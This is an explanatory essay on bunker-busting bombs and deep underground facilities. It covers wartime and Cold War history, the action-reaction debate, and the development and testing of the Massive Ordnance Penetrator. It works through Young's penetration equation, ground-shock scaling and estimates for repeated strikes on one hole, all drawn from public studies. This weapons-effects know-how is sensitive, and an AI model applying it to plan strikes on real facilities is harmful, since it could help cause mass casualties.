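# Bunker-busting bombs, deeper burial, and whether the same contest would form around AI compute

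## How bombs and bunkers came to answer each other

A bunker-busting bomb, or penetrator, has a heavy steel case that lets it drive into earth, rock or concrete before it explodes. Governments that expect such bombs put their most valued assets, such as command posts, missiles and weapons plants, under thicker concrete or deeper rock. Since the Gulf War of 1991, the United States has done much of the bomb-building and its adversaries have done much of the digging. Many accounts describe this as an action-reaction cycle, in which each side's new capability is a response to the other's last one. It is not clear that these accounts are right, because states have several reasons to dig and to buy bombs. If they are right, the same thing might happen with AI compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, since a state could bury those too and a rival could try to reach them.

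The US military calls this kind of protected site a "hard and deeply buried target". *Hard and Deeply Buried Targets*, a chapter of a 2005 National Academies study of nuclear earth-penetrating weapons, uses the term for every facility deliberately strengthened against bombs and missiles, including some above ground. An underground structure counts as deep if at least 20 metres of soil or rock lie above the roof of its working space, and as shallow otherwise. Engineers call that soil and rock the overburden.

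How a bunker is built matters as much as how deep it is. To make a cut-and-cover bunker, builders dig a hole, put up a concrete structure in it and cover it with earth. In *Deeply Buried Facilities* (2000), Lieutenant Colonel Eric Sepp of the US Air Force estimated that such bunkers reach a depth of perhaps 100 feet at most and make up the vast majority of underground facilities. The National Academies describe one national command bunker whose two-metre roof lies under five layers. From the surface down, these are three metres of packed soil, a metre of reinforced concrete, three metres of crushed rock, another metre of concrete and three more metres of soil. The two concrete layers are burster slabs, meant to break up a bomb or set it off too early.

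A tunnel facility relies on the mountain above it for protection. Crews tunnel in from a portal, the surface entrance, and dig out rooms in undisturbed rock. One missile tunnel has 120 metres of soil, weathered rock and limestone above its working area, and a command complex has between 400 and 700 metres of sandstone. The route inside is also hard to guess. Sepp calculated that with an entrance tunnel 8,000 feet long, the rooms could lie anywhere within about 4,600 acres.

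### The early rounds

Allied bombing drove German factories underground during the Second World War. In August 1943, Germany decided to move production of its V-2 rocket to an underground plant near Nordhausen. By late 1944 British intelligence was reporting an output of more than thirty rockets a day (Richelson 2012, *Underground Facilities*), and the British chiefs of staff wanted to know whether bombing could stop it. Britain by then had a bomb for heavily protected targets, the 12,000-pound Tallboy, designed by the engineer Barnes Wallis. The 22,000-pound Grand Slam followed in 1945. Both bored into the ground and did much of their damage by ground shock, the pressure wave that an explosion sends through soil or rock. The Royal Air Force used them on submarine pens, rocket sites, viaducts and a railway tunnel.

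The main penetrators of the Cold War were nuclear. The United States put its first, the Mark 8, into the stockpile in January 1952, according to the National Academies' *Earth-Penetrator Weapons*. Both superpowers buried missiles and command posts to survive a nuclear strike, and China and North Korea dug as well. China's Project 816, begun in 1966, was to house a plutonium reactor in an artificial cave of 104,000 square metres. The government scrapped it in 1982 with about 85 per cent of the work done. The project began and ended before the laser-guided penetrator of 1991 existed, so it was not a response to that weapon.

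The standard American penetrator in the Gulf War was the BLU-109, a 2,000-pound bomb with an inch-thick forged steel case. It could go through up to six feet of reinforced concrete and worked well against most Iraqi shelters and bunkers, but planners judged that it couldn't defeat some of the deeper, many-layered ones. For those, engineers improvised the GBU-28 within weeks, using surplus howitzer barrels as bomb cases. In tests this 5,000-pound weapon went through well over 100 feet of earth or 20 feet of solid concrete, according to Hart (2012), in *Defeating Hard and Deeply Buried Targets in 2035*. Aircraft dropped two of them before the war ended. The main evidence of their effect was an image of smoke coming out of an entrance after one strike, which is a weak basis for a battle damage assessment, the official estimate of what a strike destroyed.

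*The Threats Go Deep* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1997) reports what two officials of the Defense Special Weapons Agency, the Pentagon body that studied such targets, thought other governments had learned from the 1991 campaign against Iraq. Major General Gary Curtin, the director, called the spread of these targets "one of the lessons of Desert Storm", the American name for the campaign. American bombs had destroyed Iraq's cut-and-cover bunkers, so governments with something to protect no longer trusted that design and were building into mountains. George Ullrich, the civilian deputy, thought the contest over cut-and-cover bunkers was even, because both sides had to spend money, one to dig deeper and the other to build a better penetrator. He saw no such balance with tunnels, because a builder could always find a mountain deeper than the weapon would go.

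The two men proposed stopping a buried facility from working by cutting its entrances, air, power or communications instead of destroying its rooms. They called this "functional kill", but it is more commonly known as functional defeat. Ullrich pointed out that every such site needs some "umbilicals" to the outside. The attacker has to know where they are, which is harder with tunnels. Analysts can watch a cut-and-cover bunker being built, but with a tunnel they see only an entrance and a heap of spoil. In 1997 the United States set up an Underground Facility Analysis Center to work on this problem. According to Richelson, its staff grew from 20 at the start to 240 by 2009.

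The 1997 account is limited evidence because it comes from officials on the attacking side, whose agency was developing the counter-measures, and it infers other governments' motives from what they built. Curtin himself remarked that Korea had been building into mountains for many years, so at least part of the digging predates Desert Storm. Libya is a better-documented but mixed case. It began an underground chemical weapons plant near Tarhunah after the United States had drawn international attention to its surface plant at Rabta, and the Pentagon wrote in 1996 that going underground both hid the work and made it more likely to survive an attack. Exposure seems to have influenced Libya's decision at least as much as the threat of bombing.

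### Ten thousand targets

In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2001, Congress asked for a full account of the problem of hard and deeply buried targets. Bleek's *Report Says U.S. Studying New Nuclear Capabilities* recounts that the Defense and Energy departments dated their report July 2001 and submitted it in October, and that non-governmental organisations made the unclassified part public in late December. The report's best-known figure is the intelligence community's estimate of more than 10,000 potential targets of this kind worldwide, with more expected over the following decade. The departments conceded that under existing plans the United States would not be able to threaten all of them with destruction, "especially the deep underground facilities". They were looking into both conventional weapons and new or modified nuclear ones.

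Supporters of one such weapon, the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, cited the figure of 10,000 as proof that the military needed it. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis called this misleading in Arms Control Wonk's *How Many Rogue State Hard and Deeply Buried Targets?* (2005). Many of the sites were shallow cut-and-cover bunkers under less than ten feet of concrete, which bombs in service or under development could reach. The report put the number of much harder sites in the hundreds. A 1999 Defense Intelligence Agency chart indicated that most of those were in Russia or China, but supporters justified the weapon by the threat from "rogue" states such as Iran and North Korea. Lewis put the number of sites the new weapon could threaten in those states at "closer to tens".

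The National Academies made a similar estimate the same year. About a fifth of the 10,000, or roughly 2,000, had a major strategic function, and a few hundred of those were candidate targets for the nuclear penetrator. The number of known strategic sites was rising by about 10 per cent a year, mostly because American intelligence kept finding old ones and less because countries were building new ones. The rise is therefore poor evidence that American bombs were driving other countries underground.

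Lewis's objection seriously weakens the number as an argument for that weapon. It is weaker evidence that the problem was small, because a few sites can matter a great deal, as Fordow, near the Iranian city of Qom, soon did. Iran began enriching uranium there by January 2012, in halls with up to 300 feet of mountain above them, according to a figure from UN inspectors cited by Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, usually by spinning uranium gas in fast centrifuges. The machines that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs if they run for longer. Fordow therefore gave Iran a route to bomb material that most conventional weapons could not reach, and it became the site people usually had in mind when they discussed the Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP), the 30,000-pound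 American bomb.

### When a move counts as an answer

The classic statement of the action-reaction idea concerns nuclear missiles. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech given in San Francisco, Secretary of Defense McNamara (1967) said that the United States had to plan for the "worst plausible case". If both sides do that, each will build against what the other might do. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, reprinted the key passage in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). McNamara said that whatever the two governments intend, actions by either, or even "realistically potential actions", will "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". People who cite the speech tend to forget that it also described a "mad momentum", in which a weapon that works creates pressure within a country to buy far more of it than prudence requires, even without an adversary.

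In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) disputed the claim that a government necessarily answers a rival's programme. He argued that it does so only when the answer seems worth what it would have to give up elsewhere, and that a very large threat may even discourage a response by making it look futile. McNamara himself had declined to build a thick missile defence of American cities because he expected the Soviet Union to expand its missile force, so the prospect of Soviet action led to American inaction. Conversely, the United States spent heavily on continental air defence in the 1950s partly because planners had underestimated the rockets and fusion bombs that the Soviet Union would later have. If "reaction" covers all of this, including cuts and inaction, the action-reaction thesis becomes what Wohlstetter called "a portentous tautology".

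Wohlstetter (1974), in *Rivals, But No "Race"*, disputed the thesis that Americans habitually overestimated Soviet plans and then overbuilt to match. He checked 51 predictions of Soviet missile and bomber deployments that two defence secretaries had given Congress. Actual deployments exceeded the middle of the predicted range in 49 cases and the top of it in 42. American spending on strategic forces, meanwhile, had been falling since the early 1960s.

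Others took the point to its extreme and held that arms programmes simply follow their own course. Congressman Les Aspin said that the Pentagon's real competition was between the Army and the Navy, never with the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter agreed that bureaucratic rivalry strongly influenced what a country bought, but he thought those purchases still depended partly on the adversary. He also saw no reason why such rivalry should always increase spending.

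Krepon's later verdict that Washington and Moscow always competed, though not always in lockstep, seems about right. Even sceptics of the action-reaction thesis concede a link in the case of burial. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) revived Wohlstetter's case and denied that the United States had ever been the lead cause of an action-reaction arms race. *Out of Sight Should Not Mean Out of Reach*, by one of the institute's own scholars (Dodge, 2021), says that better American precision weapons had driven countries like Iran and China to build deeper and harder bunkers. It also says that new weapons against such bunkers would not start an arms race. The two statements can both be true if an arms race means only a race in nuclear weapons, which was the subject there. But the first is an action-reaction claim about digging, so anyone who accepts it should expect a better bomb to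 lead to more digging.

McNamara and Wohlstetter together suggest a two-part test for whether a new bunker or bomb was a reaction to the other side's move. The first question is whether its builder knew of that move or had reason to expect it. Curtin plainly thought such knowledge mattered, since he refused to tell reporters how deep a new penetrator could reach, on the ground that "the other guy" would then build deeper. But rivals nearly always know something about each other, so a test based on knowledge alone would let in Wohlstetter's tautology. The second question is therefore whether the knowledge changed the design, in depth, layout or weight, from what the builder would have made anyway. Showing that one bomb came before one tunnel doesn't answer either question.

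The GBU-28 meets both conditions, since engineers built it for particular Iraqi bunkers and made it heavier because of them. The Nordhausen plant meets them too, though Germany was responding to bombing in general and not to a penetrator. Project 816 fails the first condition if the move in question is the American conventional penetrator. The turn to mountains after 1991 is harder to judge. Everyone had seen what happened to Iraq's bunkers, so governments knew about the threat. A government that gave up cut-and-cover bunkers for tunnels because of what it saw did change its design, and Curtin believed that several had. But North Korea was already tunnelling, and the 1997 testimony doesn't rule out that it might have dug the same tunnels without the Gulf War.

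## How deep a bomb can go, and how far its damage reaches

A buried room is safe from a penetrator if it lies deeper than the bomb can travel and too far from the explosion to be harmed. Published formulas give estimates of both distances, and in rock both are much shorter than most accounts of the MOP imply. The fullest public treatment is the National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005), the National Academies study that supplied the definition of a deeply buried target.

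### From release to detonation

A B-2 bomber can drop the MOP from its cruising ceiling of 50,000 feet, and fins steer the bomb as it falls. The speed at impact is classified. Scientific American reports an estimate that it exceeds the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second near the ground. A longer passage of the same article, reprinted by Townhall, puts the energy of the falling bomb at 800 to 900 megajoules, which for a bomb of the MOP's weight means a speed of about 370 metres per second. The National Research Council took 500 metres per second as a reasonable maximum for a heavy bomb dropped from high altitude. Even with no air to slow it, a bomb falling from rest at 50,000 feet would reach only about 550 metres per second.

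As a bomb enters the ground, it pushes material aside, and the material pushes back on the case. The shorter the stopping distance, the greater the force. The Council calculated the deceleration of a hypothetical 2.7-tonne bomb arriving at 500 metres per second. In silty clay, it travels 79 metres and slows at an average of 161 times the acceleration of gravity (161 g). In medium-strength rock, it stops within 7.5 metres, in about three hundredths of a second, at an average of 1,700 g and a peak of 2,500 g. The case, the explosive and the electronics all have to survive that deceleration.

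A penetrator is mostly steel. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* lists the MOP at 27,125 pounds, under its nominal 30,000, and about a fifth of that (5,342 pounds) is explosive. The bomb is 20.5 feet long and 31.5 inches across, so it is nearly eight times as long as it is wide. The National Research Council recommends a length of eight to ten times the width, because a long bomb holds its course better. It also recommends a one-piece case of strong steel that resists cracking.

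The fuze controls when the explosive goes off. If it fires too early, the explosion's energy goes into the upper layers, and if it fires too late, the bomb may already have passed through the floor of the room. Some American penetrators therefore carry what the National Research Council calls a void-sensing fuze, which can detect that the bomb has broken through into an open space. The reference page *GBU-57 MOP* describes a fuze that crews can program in advance or set to respond to the structure and depth it meets. Sensing a void helps only if the bomb reaches the room. It will never reach a room under a thick mountain, so in that case the fuze only has to survive and fire near the bomb's deepest point.

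### The penetration equation

Sandia National Laboratories, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, began its penetration programme in 1960, and the National Research Council counts more than 3,000 American tests in soil, ice, rock and concrete. The engineer C. W. Young published an equation fitted to such tests in 1967. The latest version comes from Young (1997), in *Penetration Equations*. For impacts at 200 feet per second or more, it is:

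D = 0.00178 S N (W/A)^0.7 (V − 100)

- D is the distance the bomb travels through the ground, in feet, measured along its path.
- S is the penetrability of the material. It has no units, and a higher number means softer ground.
- N allows for the shape of the nose. It is about 0.85 for a blunter nose and 1.0 for a sharper one.
- W is the weight of the bomb in pounds.
- A is the area of its cross-section in square inches.
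- V is its speed at impact in feet per second.

Young did not derive the equation from the laws of motion, so its constants work only in these units. The equation assumes that the bomb stays in one piece, keeps a steady course and hits at less than 4,000 feet per second.

Depth is directly proportional to S, and S varies more than anything else in the equation. Young gives stiff silt and clay a value of 5 to 10 and suggests 0.9 for concrete when its strength is unknown. The GBU-28's test results, over 100 feet of earth or 20 feet of concrete, show a similar contrast. For rock there is a separate formula:

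S = 12 (f Q)^−0.3

Here f is the pressure, in pounds per square inch, at which an intact sample crushes when nothing supports its sides. Q runs from 0.1 to 1.0 and describes how sound the whole rock mass is. Massive rock with few cracks has a Q of 0.9, and highly fractured rock has a Q of 0.2. Because the exponent is small, doubling the rock's strength cuts the depth by only about a fifth.

Young puts the error of the penetration equation at about 10 per cent, and at 15 to 20 per cent for concrete once the uncertainty in S is included. For rock, the error in S alone is 20 per cent when the data are very good and as much as 100 per cent when Q is mostly a guess. Two geologists describing the same rock can easily differ by that much. For a planner looking at a foreign mountain through satellite images, the error is likely to be closer to 100 per cent.

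### The MOP in clay and in rock

Take the directory's weight and diameter, the Council's maximum of 500 metres (1,640 feet) per second, and a sharp nose with N at 1.0. The cross-section is 779 square inches, so W/A is 34.8 pounds per square inch, and raising that to the power 0.7 gives 12.0. The equation becomes:

D = 0.00178 × S × 1.0 × 12.0 × (1,640 − 100) = 32.9 × S feet

The National Research Council uses an S of 8 for silty clay, which falls within Young's range for stiff clay. With that value, the MOP would travel 263 feet (80 metres). For strong rock, a reasonable value of f is 13,000 pounds per square inch (90 megapascals), since many kinds of granite, basalt and limestone average more than that, according to Schiff in *Nuclear Bunker Busters*. With Q at 0.9, S comes to 0.72 and the bomb stops after 24 feet (7.2 metres), one-eleventh of the distance it would travel in the clay at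 the same speed.

| Material | S | Depth at 500 m/s | Depth at 370 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff silty clay | 8 | 80 m | 58 m |
| Low-strength rock | 1.30 | 13 m | 9.5 m |
| Strong rock, highly fractured | 1.13 | 11.4 m | 8.3 m |
| Concrete, strength unknown | 0.9 | 9 m | 6.6 m |
| Medium-strength rock | 0.76 | 7.6 m | 5.5 m |
| Strong rock, few cracks | 0.72 | 7.2 m | 5.3 m |

Geoff Brumfiel, a science editor at the American broadcaster NPR, did much the same calculation after the June 2025 attack on Fordow. In Michigan Public's *Why America's giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target* (2025), he reports depths of up to 80 metres in silty clay and about 7.9 metres in medium-strength rock. The difference from the table's 7.6 metres disappears if one uses the nominal weight of 30,000 pounds and the Council's slightly different metric constant.

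Graphics published before the attack had shown the bomb boring about 60 metres, or 200 feet, into the ground. StrategyPage's *Weapons* (2007) noted, while the MOP was still in development, that the only performance figure released was 200 feet "underground", with no material named. Later accounts named materials, and Forecast International's *With GBU-57s, U.S. Finally Deploys Weapon Designed Specifically for Iran's Hardened Nuclear Sites* (2025) credits the bomb with 200 feet of reinforced concrete or 130 feet of rock. At 500 metres per second, reaching 200 feet would need an S of about 6, the value for loose sand or stiff clay. Reaching 130 feet would need an S of about 4, and Young remarks that a material with an S above 3.5 is probably better described as hard soil than as rock.

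Schiff used a different equation and also concluded that the 200-foot figure must refer to soil and that the MOP goes less than 20 metres into rock. He noticed that two other figures in circulation, 18 metres for one grade of concrete and 2.4 metres for a grade twice as strong, cannot both be right. The 200-foot figure is quite plausible for soft ground, since the equation gives 58 metres in stiff clay at the lower impact speed, but diagrams that show the bomb reaching that depth inside a mountain are misleading.

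The estimate for rock may be too low. The National Research Council regarded such calculations as minimum depths and noted that, in tests, penetrators had gone up to 50 per cent further into rock than engineers predicted. Even doubling the estimate gives only about 15 metres.

### What a bigger bomb gains

A MOP twice as long and twice as wide would weigh eight times as much, about 217,000 pounds, but its cross-section would be only four times as large, so W/A would double. Two to the power 0.7 is about 1.6, so at the same speed it would go about 1.6 times as deep, or 39 feet in strong rock instead of 24. To go twice as deep, an enlarged copy would have to weigh nearly twenty times as much as the original, or more than 500,000 pounds.

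The exponent of 0.7 comes from fitting the data. Young had earlier used 0.5 for soil and rock and 1.0 for concrete, before finding that 0.7 worked for all three. The doubled bomb would go 1.4 times as deep with an exponent of 0.5, and twice as deep with 1.0. With any of these values, a large gain in depth requires a large increase in size.

Depth depends on weight per unit of cross-sectional area, so a narrow bomb can go as deep as a much heavier one. The National Research Council's hypothetical 2.7-tonne bomb was 37 centimetres across, which gave it almost the same ratio of weight to area as the MOP. Its calculated depth in medium-strength rock was 7.5 metres, compared with 7.6 for the MOP. The advantage of the MOP's bulk is that it can carry more explosive. The GBU-28 holds 630 pounds, according to the Council, and the MOP holds more than eight times that.

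Designers could also try for more speed, perhaps with a rocket, because depth rises almost in proportion to speed, but rock sets a limit here too. The components of an earlier nuclear penetrator could withstand a peak of 10,000 g, which limited it to 700 metres per second in medium-strength rock. The Council calculated that it would go 3.7 metres deep at that speed. Schiff adds that each pairing of bomb and target has an optimum speed, and that going too fast can sharply reduce the depth.

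### How far the explosion reaches

The explosion crushes the nearest rock. Beyond that, the ground shock weakens with distance because the wave spreads over a larger area and the rock absorbs energy as it cracks and shifts. Layers and joints in the rock also reflect or scatter part of the wave. As a rule of thumb, the distance at which a given pressure occurs grows with the cube root of the energy released, so a charge eight times as large produces the same pressure only twice as far away.

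Most of the evidence on how much pressure tunnels can withstand comes from eight underground nuclear tests that the National Research Council reviewed. Only two, Hard Hat in 1962 and Pile Driver in 1966, were dedicated experiments on structures in sound granite. Nearly all the test tunnels suffered severe damage at 1 to 1.5 kilobars or less (a kilobar is about a thousand times atmospheric pressure), though some extremely hardened ones in granite survived 3 to 4 kilobars. The Council used one kilobar as the typical strength of a tunnel and warned against expecting estimates of pressure at depth to be accurate to better than a factor of two.

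Those calculations concern nuclear weapons, but they allow a rough estimate for the MOP. A 300-kiloton weapon (equivalent to 300,000 tons of TNT) that explodes three metres down in granite produces a kilobar of pressure at a depth of 389 metres. At that shallow burial, it produces the same ground shock as a fully buried charge of about two-fifths its yield, or 120 kilotons. The MOP carries 2.4 tonnes of explosive, about 1/50,000 of that. The cube root of 50,000 is about 37, so the MOP should produce a kilobar out to about 1/37 of the distance, or a little over 10 metres. This applies the cube-root rule to a far smaller explosion, and chemical explosives differ from nuclear ones, so the true distance could be half or twice that.

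Including the 7 metres the bomb travels underground, one MOP might collapse a tunnel in strong rock down to about 18 metres below the surface. Parts of Fordow are much deeper, under 90 metres of mountain. Schiff cautions that ground shock can damage vibration-sensitive equipment much further away than it can collapse a roof. The depth limit for damaging fragile machines such as centrifuges must therefore be greater, by an amount that depends on the machines and their mountings.

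Doubling the bomb in every dimension would make it eight times heavier and extend the zone of collapse from about 18 metres to about 33. A defender could cancel that gain by building 15 metres deeper. These numbers are rough, but they explain why George Ullrich of the Defense Special Weapons Agency did not see an even contest between penetrators and tunnels.

### Repeated hits and crooked paths

An attacker can drop several bombs on one spot. TWZ's *Everything We Just Learned About The GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator Strikes On Iran* describes this as part of how the Air Force generally uses the MOP, with each bomb drilling deeper than the last. This works because broken rock is much easier to penetrate than intact rock. Young gives rock rubble an S of 2 to 4, though he advises caution in using that range.

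His method for layered ground gives an estimate of how much deeper repeated strikes on the same hole might reach. If the first MOP turns the 24 feet it has crossed into rubble with an S of 3, the second loses about an eighth of its speed in that rubble, enters fresh rock and stops at 44 feet. The third reaches 61 feet and the sixth 94. The gains shrink because each bomb has more rubble to cross, and no number of bombs can get past about 99 feet (30 metres), the depth at which a MOP would stop in rubble alone. The calculation rests on the generous assumption that every bomb enters the same hole and runs straight, but it leaves out the rock that each explosion shatters ahead of the next bomb, which could add some metres at every step.

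Bombs do not always travel straight through rock. Most rock consists of layers of different strength, often sloping and broken by joints and faults, and the National Research Council calls massive, uniform formations rare. When one side of the nose meets harder rock than the other, the uneven force turns the bomb and can bend it. Raymond Jeanloz, a Berkeley professor who helped to write the study, told Michigan Public that fractures or gaps can deflect a bomb on its way down and disperse the blast. Highly fractured rock also lets the MOP go deeper, 11 metres instead of 7, but Young thought cracks might affect a bomb's course and survival even more than its depth.

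Penetration also depends on the angle of impact. For the W61, a nuclear penetrator cancelled in 1992, the best impact was within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the surface, with the bomb pointing within 2 degrees of its direction of travel. A steep mountainside makes a near-perpendicular impact harder to achieve, and a defender may choose or shape the ground for that reason.

### The nuclear penetrator

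Congress asked for the National Research Council's 2005 study because the Bush administration was considering a new nuclear weapon for these targets. The council concluded that many of the more important strategic sites were beyond the reach of conventional penetrators, and that only nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy them. These sites were command centres and missile tunnels between 100 and 400 metres down, with a few at 500 or 700 metres. Most were less than 250 metres deep. The far more numerous cut-and-cover bunkers are much shallower. The Academies' press release, *Many Deaths Still Expected With Earth-Penetrating Nuclear Weapons* (2005), therefore overstated the depth when it called 250 metres typical of most underground facilities.

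A nuclear penetrator goes no deeper than a conventional one, but it doesn't need to. When a nuclear weapon explodes on the surface, most of its energy goes into the air. Burying it a few metres increases the ground shock so much that a weapon with 15 to 25 times less yield can do the same damage to a tunnel. Most of the gain comes from those first few metres. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Earth-Penetrating Weapons* estimates that a 10-kiloton weapon one metre down does as much underground damage as 200 kilotons on the surface, and that at five metres the surface equivalent rises only to 320 kilotons. The National Research Council likewise found that three metres captured most of the benefit, and that going deeper mainly increased the risk of breaking the weapon.

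Even so, an accurately delivered weapon of less than 10 kilotons could destroy targets only down to about 85 metres with high probability. The limit was about 200 metres for 300 kilotons and about 300 metres for a megaton (1,000 kilotons). The deepest known command complexes were deeper still. A 300-kiloton weapon had a 95 per cent chance of destroying a typical tunnel in granite down to about 250 metres if half of such weapons fell within 10 metres of the aim point, but only down to about 150 metres if half fell within 100 metres. All these estimates assumed that the attacker knew the site's location and layout, which the National Research Council thought unlikely for the vast majority of targets.

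No penetrator could go deep enough to contain the fallout. Containing the radioactive gases from a 300-kiloton explosion would require placing the weapon about 800 metres down and carefully sealing the hole above it, but a penetrator leaves its hole open. Penetrators reduce casualties only because a smaller weapon can destroy the same target. For a given yield, by the study's estimate, a weapon a few metres down would cause practically the same number of casualties as one on the surface.

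The National Research Council estimated the casualties from attacking a target 70 metres under Washington, D.C. A 10-kiloton penetrator would kill or seriously injure about 100,000 people, compared with 800,000 for the 250-kiloton surface explosion needed to produce the same shock at that depth. Fallout would account for about three-quarters of the 100,000. Both figures assume that everyone is outdoors and stays there, and sheltering indoors could cut casualties near a city by a factor of up to four. For a 300-kiloton attack on a command centre near the middle of a city of three million, estimated deaths from acute radiation ranged from 90,000 to 800,000 depending on the wind direction. Overall, the council expected between thousands and more than a million casualties from attacks in or near cities, and between hundreds and hundreds of thousands from attacks in remote areas. It put the uncertainty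 in such estimates at about a factor of ten.

The United States considered a weapon called the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator. It already had one nuclear penetrator, the B61-11 bomb, but that bomb could not survive impact with some kinds of ground. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bunker Busters*, the new weapon would be an existing bomb, most likely the B83, in a stronger case. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld described the project in 2003 as a study and "nothing more". The next budget request projected $484.7 million over five years in case the weapon went ahead. Supporters argued that it would deter hostile states by threatening leadership bunkers and weapons plants. Critics replied that it would make nuclear use more likely and encourage other countries to acquire nuclear weapons.

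Congress gave the project no money for fiscal year 2005. It made that decision before the Academies published their casualty estimates in April 2005, so those estimates cannot explain it. In October 2005 Senator Pete Domenici announced that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, had dropped its funding request for fiscal year 2006. The agency then closed the project.

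The design counts as a reaction under the two-part test because it was meant to reach buried sites that the B61-11 could not. But the United States never built it, which fits Wohlstetter's view that a government responds to a rival's move only when the response seems worthwhile. Congress instead gave the Defense Department $4 million to study a conventional penetrator.

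## How the Massive Ordnance Penetrator was developed

By the time Congress paid for that study, the Pentagon had begun work on a conventional bomb for the same targets. The United States had built a 44,000-pound bomb, the T12, in the 1940s, but interest in such large bombs faded once the country had nuclear weapons. In 2002 Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin were working on a 30,000-pound penetrator nicknamed Big BLU. Technical problems and a shortage of money ended that project.

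The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) began testing the MOP with the Air Force Research Laboratory in 2004, according to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *Massive Ordnance Penetrator* (2015). DTRA succeeded the Defense Special Weapons Agency, whose officials had described the move into mountains in 1997. The Air Force says it had a "long-standing requirement" for such a weapon, but at this stage the project was only a technology demonstration. DTRA had to show that the bomb could work, and nobody had yet committed to buying any.

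### From demonstration to weapon

The first explosive test took place on 14 March 2007 in DTRA's test tunnel at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. In this static test, the team set the bomb off in place without dropping it, so the test could show what the explosive would do to a tunnel but not whether the bomb could reach one. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time that the work could lead to the "potential acquisition of such a weapon in the future".

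According to *MOPping Up*, Defense Industry Daily's chronology of the programme, the B-52's existing bomb racks could not hold the MOP. Engineers had to design a new one, which delayed the first test drop from August 2007 to June 2008. DTRA finished its demonstration in January 2010 after five drops from a B-52.

The Pentagon wanted the stealthy B-2 to carry the MOP in combat and never planned to use the B-52, probably because any site worth attacking with a MOP would have strong air defences. Crews loaded a 20-foot mock-up into a B-2 training bay in December 2007, and in April 2009 Air Force and company teams confirmed that the bomb and its mountings would fit. In the summer of 2009 the Pentagon asked Congress for money to have the weapon ready by July 2010.

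In February 2010 the Air Force took over the MOP as a "quick reaction capability", a faster route into service than the normal purchasing process. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) describes the first task as redesigning the B-52 demonstrator bomb so that a B-2 could carry it. The schedule slipped to December 2010 and then slipped again. Boeing received orders for eight bombs in April 2011 and eight more in August. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP)* gives 2011 as the year the weapon entered service. By November 2015 the Air Force had contracted for 20.

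### Redesigns, 2012 to 2017

In January 2012 the Wall Street Journal reported that early tests indicated the MOP could not destroy some of Iran's facilities, either because they were too deep or because Iran had added fortifications. The Pentagon had secretly asked Congress for money to make the bomb penetrate deeper. In April Boeing won a contract for what the Air Force called an "enhanced threat response redesign". According to Defense Industry Daily, the Journal reported in May 2013 that the upgrades were specifically for Fordow. They included more precise guidance, resistance to jamming and a fuze adjusted to survive layers of granite and steel.

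The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) published short unclassified summaries of the tests. In April 2012 the office judged the MOP effective against "selected" hardened targets. The Air Force then redesigned a critical part, which DOT&E did not identify, and tested it twice on a rocket-driven sled that runs along a track at high speed. After five more drops from B-2s, DOT&E considered the redesigned weapon adequate for every target on the target list at the time. That list is secret, so the finding does not show whether the deepest parts of Fordow were on it.

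Four further phases of testing followed, under the name Enhanced Threat Response.

| Stage | Bombs dropped | What the tests examined or found |
|---|---|---|
| First redesign, 2012 | 5 | The new critical part; all five drops succeeded |
| Phase 1, 2013 | 2 | Whether the bomb could cope with GPS jamming |
| Phase 2, 2014–15 | 3 | Changes to the weapon, including a drop on a concrete slab |
| Phase 3, 2016 | 4 | Success, but results differed significantly from predictions |
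| Phase 4, 2016–17 | 5 | Success overall, with one partial failure |

DOT&E reports that in 2013 the Air Force abandoned one drop because of a badly soldered wire and another because of a recessed connector pin. The partial failure of January 2017 was more serious. DOT&E thought that this kind of failure occurred only in specific circumstances and with the wrong tactics, but it asked the Air Force to find the root cause. DOT&E has not published what phases 2 to 4 changed in the weapon, so it is impossible to say what each was meant to fix.

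Phases 3 and 4 each included a test with three bombs on a single target. These may have been rehearsals for dropping one MOP after another into the same hole, although the public summaries don't give the aim points. In TWZ's *Los Alamos Scientist's Insights On The GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator*, Gary Stradling, a former DTRA division chief, recalls colleagues discussing such "sequential miracles", in which each bomb would have to avoid the blast of the previous one and still hit the loosened rock. In about 2012 or 2013, Stradling stood at the edge of a hole made by a MOP on a mountain at White Sands. The hole led down into a chamber that miners had cut into hard rock to resemble a real facility. This is good evidence that the bomb could break into a room in rock, but without the chamber's depth, it doesn't show how far a MOP penetrates.

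### A fuze for rooms that analysts cannot see

A fuze with a fixed delay works well only if planners know roughly how deep the room is and how hard the rock above it is. In July 2018 the Pentagon approved an urgent request for a fuze that would depend less on this information, and the Air Force started a programme the next month. The Large Penetrator Smart Fuze was meant to let the MOP threaten more targets about which the United States had "limited threat intelligence", according to DOT&E's *Massive Ordnance Penetrator Modification*. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) describes the change as mainly a software one, which the service would make to its existing GBU-57E/B bombs. TWZ's *Massive Ordnance Penetrator Bunker Buster Grows More Potent Thanks To New Tests* counts at least five variants of the MOP, the latest being the GBU-57F/B.

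In December 2020, a B-2 dropped a live MOP on a simple tunnel at White Sands to test the first version of the fuze. Three more live drops, in August 2021, November 2021 and May 2022, tested the performance of the whole bomb. The Air Force carried out two full-scale tests in fiscal year 2024, mainly to confirm that it had fixed a problem in fitting the MOP to the B-2. DOT&E reports that the second also used the smart fuze against a full-scale target.

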